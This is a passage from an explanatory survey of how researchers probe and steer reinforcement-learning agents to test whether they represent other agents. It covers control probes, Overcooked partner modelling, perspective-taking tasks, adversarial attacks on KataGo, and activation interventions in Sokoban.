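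Two papers criticise the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels can create a rather trivial task, on which a probe that only memorises does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the network was random, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe.

For agents, the more serious problem is choosing what to shuffle. If a researcher shuffled the partners' landmarks across all episodes, the control probe would score about 33%, and the real probe would look good even if it had read only the ego agent's own landmark. A control from research on language models avoids this problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states at the same position in a text, to rule out that a probe was just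 using position. The real probes still beat these controls in all 50 comparisons.

In the landmark task, the researcher would shuffle a partner's labels only among episodes in which the ego agent covered the same landmark. Each group keeps its mix of labels, so the control probe can still use the ego agent's plan and scores about 50%. Any accuracy above that comes from something other than the ego agent's plan. A stricter version would also group episodes by which landmark is closest to the partner.

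If a probe pools several time steps, the researcher also has to keep each episode together when splitting the data. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so the probe could otherwise match a test step to its neighbours in the training data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied the same principle to sequence tasks by shuffling the labels of whole trajectories, and its control probes stayed at the baseline.

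A researcher could also test the probe on an unfamiliar partner by training it on games between familiar agents and then applying it, unchanged, to games with a Sheldon agent. The most informative episodes are those where the Sheldon agent passes one landmark on the way to another. If the probe predicts the closer landmark until the partner has gone past it, the network encodes an assumption about agents in general. A network would need memory to learn from the partner's previous behaviour and identify the true destination earlier.

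### Capture the Flag and Dota 2

Researchers had already probed agents with memory in much larger games, with some of these controls in place. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to steal each other's flag, and each agent sees only its own first-person view.

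The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?". They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the agent's hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on separate episodes. They also probed an untrained network.

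The probes were scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing therefore scores 50%, however rare "yes" is. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by self-play. Information about the teammate's situation became decodable later in training than immediately useful information about the flags.

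Jaderberg and colleagues report a unit that was active if and only if the teammate was holding the flag. The unit may represent the teammate, or it may just respond to the flag's status, which players can see on their screens. In one example, a similar unit for an opponent holding the flag was sensitive to the opponents at first, then to the on-screen information once the flag had been returned.

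Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has "knowledge" of a feature if a probe can predict it accurately, whether or not the agent uses the information. The probe questions also concern the state of the game more than any player's goals. Even those about the future extend little more than a second ahead, and a teammate's current movement may be enough to predict what happens in that time.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) examined predictions of events much further in the future. OpenAI Five consisted of five recurrent networks, each controlling one character in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The researchers trained decoders to predict events from the networks' hidden states, including when the enemy team would destroy one of the agents' buildings.

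Training covered only 34 seconds of a game at a time, so many of these events lay beyond the available data. The researchers therefore built the labels much like a value function. The label is 1 just before an event and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step. At the end of each 34-second segment, the decoder's own prediction stands in for the unseen future. These predictions have their own form of value ambiguity, because an output of 0.37 could mean either that an event is certain to happen in about two minutes or that there is a 37% chance it is about to happen.

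In 1,000 self-play games, predictions of the team's own objectives were best after 10,000 versions of the agent, while predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower until an enemy hero came to defend it.

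The different learning curves suggest that information about the enemy isn't just a by-product of the team's own plan. But the decoders were multi-layer networks, which can do more of the prediction themselves than a linear probe can, and Raiman and colleagues don't report how well the same decoders would do with raw observations. A decoder could learn from positions alone that a badly defended tower with three enemies beside it is likely to fall. In self-play, the enemy is also a current or past version of the same agent, so the network could predict the enemy's behaviour from what it would do itself. This approach worked poorly in the card game study by Barros and colleagues when the opponent had learned in a different way.

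### Recent probes of behaviour and traffic

A network can learn to represent goals by learning to predict behaviour. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of agents pursuing sequences of subgoals in a grid world. The records didn't state the subgoals, but linear probes could decode them from the deeper layers. However, the transformer learned as an observer predicting the agents. Training an agent on its own reward encourages it to represent another agent's goal only if doing so helps it earn more reward.

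Driving gives an agent a reason to predict what other vehicles will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed simulated driving policies for the future positions of surrounding vehicles. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning, while others were trained to imitate recorded traffic. The probes predicted which of 64 squares a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Most vehicles' current positions predict their future positions fairly well, so the researchers subtracted the score of a probe on the raw inputs from the scores of the probes on the policies.

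Probes on the trained networks did better than the probe on the raw inputs, mainly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. Training the reinforcement learning policy on more scenes improved its driving but hardly changed the gain on each type of manoeuvre. The raw-input probe was linear, so the gain could again come partly from the networks putting the same information in a form that is easier for a linear probe to read. The probes predicted a vehicle's position in the next few seconds, which is much narrower than its destination or its driver's plan.

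Jeon and colleagues then looked at the moments before collisions. The probes' signal for vehicles close to the car became strong only in the last second, which the researchers interpret as the policies detecting the danger too late. They had few collisions to study for the reinforcement learning policy, and looking only at crashes selects the cases in which prediction was most likely to have failed. Studying near misses would show whether an earlier signal helps the car avoid a crash.

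Besides decoding the activations, the researchers edited them for a chosen vehicle so that the probe placed that vehicle somewhere else. For the reinforcement learning policy, this changed the car's own planned path in 37 of 58 cases. This is evidence that later layers use the information, though the researchers read the planned path from the network with another probe rather than measuring it from the car's driving.

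## Experiments that change the other agent

In ordinary play or traffic, the scene usually changes when the other agent does, so a researcher who sees a value estimate or a probe's output change can't tell which one caused it. An experiment can separate the two by keeping the physical situation fixed and changing only the other agent, or only the ego agent's evidence about it. If the network holds an estimate of that agent and uses it, its values, hidden state and behaviour should change accordingly.

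### One room, two partners

Suppose the ego agent is waiting at a locked door and earns 1 if its partner brings the key. Helpful partners bring it with probability 0.9 and unhelpful ones with probability 0.1, and both were equally common in training. If the agent gives probability p to "helpful", waiting is worth:

Q(wait) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

An agent that only averages its past rewards values waiting at 0.5, whoever its partner is. Suppose the agent first sees its partner hold a gate open, which helpful partners do four times as often as unhelpful ones. If the agent infers its partner's type, even odds that the partner is helpful become 4 to 1, p rises to 0.8, and the value of waiting rises to 0.74. Equally strong evidence that the partner is unhelpful lowers the value to 0.26. Two independent signs of helpfulness give odds of 16 to 1 and a value of about 0.85, while one sign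 of each kind returns the value to 0.5. A network is less likely to accidentally match this whole pattern than to accidentally produce a single rise.

The researcher can also test behaviour by putting a spare key in the room and setting the net value of fetching it to 0.6. The inferring agent should wait after the good sign and fetch the spare after the bad one, while the averaging agent should fetch it every time. If the inferring agent always picks the better option, the spare key means its state value falls only from 0.74 after the good sign to 0.6 after the bad one, but its action value for waiting still falls to 0.26.

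A change in the partner's distance from the ego agent would spoil the test. Suppose the helpful partner walks towards the ego agent with the key and ends up 2 steps away, while the unhelpful partner wanders off and ends up 12 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, the averaging agent values waiting at 0.5 × 0.95², or about 0.45, in the first case and 0.5 × 0.95¹², or about 0.27, in the second. The values differ in the predicted direction although the agent has inferred nothing about its partner. The researcher therefore has to return the partner to the same square, with the same time left, before recording any values. A network without memory can be used to check this, because its values will differ only if something in the room still does.

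A recurrent network can also fail the test by remembering that a gate opened without connecting this to the partner. Letting the gate open by itself in some episodes would reveal this, as would replacing the partner with a visibly different one after the sign, since an estimate of the first partner shouldn't carry over to the second.

### Partners of different speeds in Overcooked

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Their environment, Overcooked-AI, is a simulated kitchen where two cooks share a small space and earn reward by delivering soups. The researchers divided the work into two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. Every partner used the same two pre-trained networks, one for each job, and partners differed only in how long they paused between actions at each job,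 so a partner might prepare ingredients quickly but serve slowly.

The ego agent always paused for 2 steps. It had one extra action, which set its partner's job. Its recurrent network kept a memory of 128 numbers between steps and learned with PPO, an actor-critic method. The agent earned reward for delivering soups, with some early bonuses for intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot. The network was not explicitly trained to predict its partner.

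Three comparison agents each lacked one feature of this set-up. A feedforward network had no memory, a single-partner agent met only one partner in training, and a non-influential agent met many partners but could not direct them. The researchers compared the full agent with the first two in five kitchen layouts, using eight combinations of partner speeds and 10 random seeds. The full agent delivered more soups overall. It also matched partners to jobs better. The time a partner spent preparing ingredients correlated more strongly with how much faster it was at that job.

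These partners were unfamiliar only in how long they paused, because they used the same two underlying networks as the partners in training. Pauses lasted 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. Both lists include 2 and 3, so four of the 25 possible test combinations could also have occurred in training. A partner with different habits would have been a harder test.

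To study the hidden states, Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded episodes with 46 partners in the five layouts, with 20 seeds for each combination of agent, layout and partner. (The appendix gives 24 partners, all new to the agent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) They then averaged the hidden state from the start of the episode up to a chosen time, and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from that average.

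At the first step, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet observed its partner. Accuracy then rose in all three recurrent agents, most in the full agent and least in the non-influential one, whose final accuracy was below even that of the agent trained with a single partner.

The probe could read some information about a partner's speed from the single-partner agent's memory, even though that agent had no reason to learn to estimate speed. Slow partners leave pots unfilled and soups unserved, and a recurrent network that tracks the kitchen will carry traces of this whether or not it attributes them to the partner. The probe's extra accuracy on the full agent is therefore better evidence of partner modeling than its overall accuracy on that agent.

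### A new partner halfway through

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner without resetting the kitchen or the agent's memory. Half the training episodes included a switch at a random point in the middle part of the episode. In the test, the switch always came at step 300 of 600. A partner who was fast at ingredients and slow at serving became slow at ingredients and fast at serving.

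The rate of soup production rose, fell at the switch and rose again in all three layouts tested. Before step 300, the agent mostly assigned its partner to ingredients, and afterwards mostly to serving. When the researchers compressed the hidden states to two dimensions and plotted them, the states after the switch moved towards those from episodes in which the partner had been a fast server from the start.

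At the moment of the switch, this is nearly the fixed-situation test, since the soup in the pot and the positions of both cooks don't change. The situations then diverge, because a slow partner soon changes the kitchen. A better-controlled version would copy the game at step 300 and continue it once with the old partner and once with the new one. The difference between the copies would show how quickly the agent detects the change.

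The recovery could also come from a simpler rule that switches the partner to the other job whenever its present one is going badly. This rule requires a little memory of recent progress but no estimate of either speed. Testing the agent with a partner that is slow at both jobs, but slower at serving, would distinguish the two explanations. An agent following the rule would keep moving the partner back and forth, while an agent that remembered both speeds would try each job and then keep the partner on ingredients. The better matching of partners to jobs in the first experiment favours remembered speeds, but it doesn't exclude a rule that switches quickly after a bad assignment.

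The hidden state and the behaviour both changed as predicted. Mon-Williams and colleagues do not report the third quantity in the fixed-situation test, the critic's value. It might have been informative at step 300, where a critic still predicting returns based on the old partner should overestimate the reward from future soups until it received evidence of the change.

### Why influence over the partner mattered

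An invented example shows how the extra action changes the incentives. Suppose each soup takes ten actions to prepare the ingredients and ten to serve. The ego agent acts every third step at either job, while its partner acts every second step when preparing ingredients but only every tenth step when serving. If the partner prepares and the ego agent serves, the jobs take 20 and 30 steps and happen at the same time, so the team finishes a soup every 30 steps. If they swap jobs, the partner needs 100 steps to serve each soup, and the team loses more than two thirds of its output. The right assignment therefore depends on the agents' speeds, which a single image of the kitchen doesn't show.

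Without the extra action, the ego agent can do quite well by looking at the kitchen. If onions are piling up and nobody is serving, it serves. It needs to know which work is undone, and it can see this without knowing whether the cause is a slow partner or a recent start. This agrees with Nayebi's theorem, under which the only distinctions an agent must remember to perform well are those its tasks reward.

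The speed of the ego agent had a similar effect. Mon-Williams and colleagues report that a faster ego agent learned a policy that ignored its partner's traits, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. A slower one struggled to learn an effective policy. They chose the 2-step pause deliberately, and partner modelling might well be absent in many other kitchens.

Influence also changes what the agent can learn about its partner, which complicates the comparison. An influential agent can try its partner at both jobs whenever it likes. The non-influential agent could not choose its partner's job, so the researchers switched the job halfway through to let the agent see both. Before the switch, the agent's hidden state could contain little about the job the partner had not yet done. Its lower probe accuracy may therefore reflect a lack of evidence as well as a lack of incentive to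 model the partner. A fairer comparison would record the assignments an influential agent made and impose the same sequence on a non-influential agent's partner. Both agents would then see the same work from their partners, but only the influential agent could use what it saw to assign jobs.

### Limits of the Overcooked evidence

The probe's test set is less demanding than it looks, because every partner in it also appears in the training set. For each partner, the researchers put 16 of the 20 episodes in the training set and the other 4 in the test set. Suppose that each partner leaves its own recognisable pattern in the 128 numbers, and that these patterns have nothing to do with speed. A linear classifier can ordinarily fit any labelling of 46 points in 128 dimensions, so the probe could learn which speed goes with each partner's pattern and do well in the test.

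Splitting the data by partner would rule this out. If the probe were trained without a partner with pauses of 3 and 8, it could succeed on that partner only by reading speed from a direction in the activations that encodes speed the same way for all partners. Recognising familiar partners reaches only the third grade of modelling, while the fourth requires an estimate for an unfamiliar partner. The agent's behaviour with new speeds supports the fourth grade for this one trait. The probes add less evidence than they would have with the stricter split, although the two-dimensional plots suggest that partners with similar speeds lie near each other.

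The results look somewhat stronger because the accuracy score is "distance-aware", giving credit for near misses, and because the researchers kept only the best of five training runs for each agent on each layout. The results therefore show what this training can produce, but not how often it does. The researchers also did not alter any activations to see whether the agent would then reassign its partner, so they showed only a correlation between the decoded speeds and the assignments.

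The third experiment used "blind" agents, which received only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding, and couldn't perceive their partner. The partners now did only the ingredients job and differed in how often they acted at random. In testing, competent partners acted at random 0, 5 or 10% of the time, and hopeless ones 90, 95 or 100%. Over five layouts, the blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a single-partner agent and 1.08 for a memoryless one.

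Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that these agents, too, developed internal representations of their partners, but the main text and appendix support this only with behaviour and give no probe results for the blind agents. The memoryless agent is a weak comparison because an agent that can't see the pot needs memory just to track what is in it. The gap between 9.43 and 1.08 is therefore little evidence about partners in particular. The gap to 5.8 is more relevant, but training with erratic partners also exposes an agent to more varied kitchen states, which could make it more robust without any estimate of who caused them. The scores also average over excellent and useless partners, so they don't show whether the agent treated the two differently. A blind agent could learn to reach for soup and, if its hands are still empty, go for an onion instead, without remembering anything about its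 partner beyond the last attempt.

### What another agent can see

What another agent can see is harder to observe directly than its speed, which eventually shows in its behaviour, and experiments on it have a longer history in animals. Labash, Aru and colleagues took the task in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) from a study of chimpanzees. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other from separate cages with food between them. The dominant usually takes any food that both can reach, but the subordinate got more when there was a piece the dominant could not see.

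In the simulated version, only the subordinate acts. It starts on the left edge of a grid, while the dominant and one piece of food appear at random places within a 5 by 5 area. Both agents see everything in the half of the world in front of them. The subordinate gains 1,000 for eating food the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food the dominant can see. It also loses 0.1 for every step. To choose correctly, it has to combine the dominant's position, the direction the dominant faces and the food's position.

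Turning the dominant around while leaving everything else in place gives a fixed-situation test, since it changes whether the agent should take the same food on the same square. Labash and colleagues tested their agents from every allowed starting arrangement, including pairs that differ only in which way the dominant faces. Their best agent took the food in 93.38% of the cases in which it should and left it in 99.3% of the cases in which it shouldn't take it. These two rates add up to almost 193%, whereas they would add up to about 100% for an agent that ignored which way the dominant faced, because it would take the food about as often when it shouldn't as when it should.

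The network is also well suited to a reading of its values. It is a duelling Q-network, which computes a state value and an advantage for each action, then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)

For the best action, the last two terms cancel, so V(s) is the value of acting well from here on. Before discounting, an accurate V should be close to 1,000 when the dominant faces away from the food. When the dominant faces the food, it should be about −10, the penalty for doing nothing for the full 100 steps. Labash and colleagues could easily have logged V as the dominant turned, but they instead trained linear probes to decode whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded in three of the four types of agent. The information became easier to decode through the network's layers up to around the recurrent layer, then slightly harder towards the output.

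The four types of agent saw the grid either as a fixed map or from their own position, and moved either by compass direction or relative to their own heading. The type that both saw and moved from its own point of view performed best by far, while the worst type took permitted food only 32.59% of the time. The order reversed when Labash and colleagues trained the networks only to answer whether the dominant agent saw the food. Networks with the map exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those with the agent's own view reached about 83% after twenty. An agent can therefore fail the behavioural test because it has trouble steering, even if its input makes the other agent's view easy to work out.

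### The behaviour-rule objection

Comparative psychologists have long argued over whether animals that pass such tests understand that others see or have only learned rules about visible behaviour. A subordinate chimpanzee may have learned only that taking food in front of a dominant's face leads to trouble. It would then pass the test without understanding that the dominant can see.

The rule for Labash and colleagues' agents is easy to write down. If the dominant faces east, the agent should leave the food unless it lies further west than the dominant. Each of the other three directions also needs only one comparison. The grid contains no obstacles, so "the dominant sees it" and "it isn't behind the dominant" are equivalent in every training and test episode. The environment also delivers the punishment while the dominant itself does nothing, so a spotlight that lit half the room would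 create exactly the same task.

Defenders of mental-state explanations can reply that a rule of this kind stops being simple as cues and responses multiply. Suppose an agent uses four cues to tell whether another agent can see something (its orientation, an open line of sight, good light and the absence of a blindfold) in five situations (stealing, hiding, pointing, warning and waiting). Separate rules would need 4 × 5 = 20 links, whereas one internal variable for "it sees this" would need 4 + 5 = 9, with four links into the variable and five out. If the agent learns what a blindfold does while stealing food, the shared variable should also let it hide food correctly from a blindfolded rival on the first attempt. An agent with separate rules would have to learn that case from scratch.

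Such a variable would explain Labash and colleagues' probe result, but the four comparisons would explain it equally well, because their result has to be somewhere in the network before the agent can act on it. The study used one task with one response, so it could not test whether the variable would transfer to another.

Another reply uses the agent's own experience. The agent first learns, while alone, that it can see through red screens but not through blue ones, which look alike from outside except for their colour. The experimenter then puts a red or blue screen in front of the dominant. The agent has never seen a dominant near a screen, so it can't rely on a learned rule about how dominants behave there. If it takes the food behind the blue screen and leaves the food behind the red one, it has applied a fact about its own sight to the dominant's. A critic could still propose that the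 agent uses a general rule about screens and eyes, but using such a rule would involve much of what people mean by representing what another can see.

People learn about other minds only from visible behaviour, so a critic who accepts no behavioural evidence that an agent models others would have to doubt that people do too. The objection that an agent may just be following a rule about behaviour works best when it names the rule and a situation in which that rule fails. Artificial agents are better subjects than chimpanzees for testing such a rule, because the researcher knows every episode they have experienced and can guarantee that a cue is new.

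Studies of people distinguish knowing what another person sees (level 1) from knowing how it looks to them (level 2). Children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tests without training on the task, but the simulated agents needed thousands of episodes of it. Labash and colleagues therefore claim only "level 0" for them, meaning level 1 behaviour after extensive training. This is the lowest of the five grades, a reaction to another agent's position and orientation, because the dominant has no behaviour to predict.

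The objection is weaker against the Overcooked study. A partner's speed is just how often it acts and involves no hidden mental state, so an agent that has summarised it correctly has what it needs. It is still unclear whether the agent has such a summary or only reacts to the latest delay.

### Go opponents from outside self-play

Changing the opponent can also expose an assumption that ordinary games never test. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human professional at its usual settings. Its network has a policy output, which suggests moves, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, it also searches through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". KataGo learned by playing itself, and its value output learned to predict the winner of those games. The search uses KataGo's own policy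 to choose the opponent's moves. The value output and the search therefore both assume an opponent who plays like KataGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search took KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network. It loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games.

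The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. In Go, a group with no empty points next to it is captured, and losing the ring decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually and were less confident. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes victims that stayed confident many moves after the game was irreversibly lost.

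There are two possible explanations for the 99% estimate. It may be roughly right against the opponent KataGo assumes, a copy of itself, but wrong against the adversary. If KataGo took over the adversary's stones, it might miss the capture too, and the player with the ring would win. Alternatively, KataGo may overestimate the chances of the player with the ring against any opponent. Replaying the same position many times with KataGo on both sides would help separate these explanations, because only the opponent would change.

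Much of the evidence points to the shape on the board. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo was still playing against itself, but the new positions steadily reduced the original adversary's success, which reached 0 wins in 50 games against one later network.

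But the positions were missing from KataGo's training because its opponent was a copy of itself, and two copies almost never build these rings against each other. The value output therefore had little chance to learn what the rings are worth. The assumption about the opponent affected the estimate through both the moves KataGo expected and the boards it had learned from.

### Later defences

Patching one kind of position did not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the patched network at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new victim. The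 third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New adversaries beat all of them:

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
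| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that more search reduced the first figure to 27% at 65,536 visits. The new adversary's 81% fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. The gift attack, the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring, also works less well against deep search. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones expecting to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture.

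The vision transformer had a different architecture and trained from scratch on its own games, yet it developed the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They think self-play is a likely cause, because playing an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

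The arms race is the closest of the three to training with varied opponents. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The next adversary could usually beat the victim by slightly changing the size of the ring or putting a different group inside it. These variations hardly matter to a human player, who can counter all of them about equally easily. The victim seems to have learned to counter the particular attacks it met, but little about the kind of opponent who makes them.

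KataGo has no way to hold such an estimate. Its network stays the same from game to game, so it plays the same way against an opponent who has just won fifty times with rings as it does against a new one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while its opponents look for weaknesses, as well as training methods that use a population of strategies. Updating the victim would be a step towards adapting to an unfamiliar agent, while training with a population would only widen the range of opponents over which the value averages.

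The adversary had the better model of its opponent in these games. It had learned little about Go, but it predicted KataGo's moves using KataGo's own network. When Wang and colleagues set it against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it still predicted KataGo's moves and won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games, respectively. These programs may also be less vulnerable to the rings it had learned to build, so its inaccurate model of them may not explain the whole drop in win rate.

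Another of KataGo's outputs could help explain why its win estimate collapses so late. During training, the network learns to predict the opponent's next move, which speeds up learning, but the program doesn't use this prediction during play. A researcher could log the prediction over the moves before a capture. If the network gives the capturing move a high probability while its win estimate stays at 99%, it is predicting the move but misestimating its consequences. If the probability stays near zero, the network is failing to predict the move.

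## Interventions on what the network represents

A log of KataGo's predictions, like a probe, can show what a network computes about its opponent, but not whether that computation affects its play. To test whether an agent's behaviour depends on the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and see what the agent does.

### Why decodable information may go unused

Networks often carry information that plays no part in the current decision. A feature of the input can pass through several layers because training did not reward removing it. A layer that feeds both a policy and a value output may hold information that only the value output uses. Other information matters only in certain situations, such as a partner's destination when the two agents' routes cross.

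An intervention can also fail to change the agent's behavior even when the agent uses the information. Suppose two activations indicate whether the partner is heading right, the first very reliably and the second with more noise. A probe trained for accuracy will rely mostly on the first. If the policy depends only on the second, pushing the activations along the probe's direction will hardly affect the agent's action.

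In general, suppose a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activations with weights v. Adding α times the probe's direction w changes that sum by:

α (v · w) = α |v| |w| cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two directions. If they are perpendicular, the change is zero. In a space of d dimensions, cos θ for a random direction is typically around 1/√d in size, or about 0.02 for 2,000 activations. A random push of the same length therefore usually has a small effect, and a push along the probe's direction needs to have a larger one.

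### Three tests and their controls

In the earlier locked-door example, waiting for the partner is worth 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the agent's probability that the partner is helpful. Fetching the spare key is worth 0.6. With no evidence, p is 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.5 and the agent fetches the spare key.

In one test, the researcher trains a probe to tell helpful partners from unhelpful ones, then steers the agent by adding the probe's "helpful" direction to its hidden state in an episode without evidence about the partner. If the agent uses a model of its partner and the push is as strong as the earlier good sign, p should rise to 0.8 and the value of waiting to 0.74, so the agent should wait. An equal push the other way should lower the value of waiting to 0.26, but the state value should stay at 0.6 because the agent can still fetch the spare.

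As a control, the researcher adds many random directions of the same length, which should not produce this pattern. The researcher also raises the value of the spare key to 0.8, which should make the agent fetch it even after the "helpful" push. If the agent waits anyway, the direction may encode its own plan to wait and nothing about the partner.

In another test, activation patching, the researcher runs one episode with a good sign and one with a bad sign, brings both to the same physical situation, and copies chosen activations from the first into the second. If those activations hold the estimate that the agent uses, the value of waiting should rise from 0.26 to 0.74 and the agent should stop fetching the spare. Copying the whole hidden state shows only whether anything in memory matters, so testing the probe's direction requires copying just the component along it. One control adds a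 random vector of the same length as the copied difference. Another copies from a different episode with a bad sign, which should change nothing.

The researcher can also remove the probe's direction:

h ← h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The agent should then be unable to tell the two partners apart. Its values for waiting, 0.74 and 0.26, should converge, ideally to 0.5, and it should fetch the spare in both cases. It should still be able to walk to the key. Setting the component to zero may not be neutral, so replacing it with its average over many episodes is safer.

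Removing a random direction is a weak control in a large network, because one random direction usually accounts for very little of the variation in the activations. A stricter control removes a direction that encodes something equally prominent, such as the gate's colour. The CoinRun experiment by Hilton and colleagues had a check of this kind, in which removing the feature for left-moving enemies hardly changed the failures due to buzzsaws. If removing a direction has no effect, the network may still hold the same information elsewhere.

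All three tests need a specific prediction of how behaviour will change, because almost any large disruption changes it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), skipping one component in a single layer changed the agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases. That intervention wasn't designed to produce a particular action, so the paper treats it as a control for disruption.

### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

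The clearest example of these interventions comes from Sokoban, a single-player puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without an explicit model of its environment. In each of three layers, the agent's recurrent network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board, so the researchers could probe each square separately.

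For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, as expected if the agent were using the time to improve a plan.

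To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step, they added the "never" direction to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction of travel at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, compared with random directions of similar length:

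| Route changed | Directions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly did better than random directions, and the agent's decoded plan also changed to the long route. Random directions may sometimes have worked because a disturbance on the short route was enough to make the agent avoid it. For the agent's path, the standard deviation over five sets of random directions was between 33 and 38 percentage points, so comparing with only one set could have been very misleading.

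The strength and location of the push also mattered. A weak push did not change the plan, while a strong one probably produced activations unlike any that occurred in training. Two other Sokoban agents needed pushes four times as large. In one of them, which had nine layers, redirecting a box worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that this agent represents its plans for boxes at several layers but changes them at only one.

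*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that had to work out a city's state or country to reach an answer. The state or country was readable at two positions in the prompt, but swapping it at one position redirected the answer more often than swapping it at the other.

The Sokoban plans concern the agent's own moves and their effects on boxes, which have no policy. Bush and colleagues also trained an agent on Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player, but probed only for the agent's own path over the next 16 steps. The results therefore don't show whether the agent represented where the ghosts would go.

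### A partner's destination in three corridors

In an exploratory blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) applied this approach to a partner. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid and must reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Each knows only its own goal, and they receive a penalty if they collide by entering a bottleneck together. Both agents use a modified version of the Sokoban architecture and share one set of weights.

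A probe on one agent's hidden state predicted its partner's corridor. Its macro F1 score, which averages performance over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at step zero, about the same as guessing, to 0.903 by step five. The low starting score suggests that the probe had no access to the partner's private goal and wasn't ruling out a corridor by reading the agent's own goal. But the agent can see its partner walking, and by step five the partner's position may reveal its corridor. The post reports no probe on the raw observations to check this.

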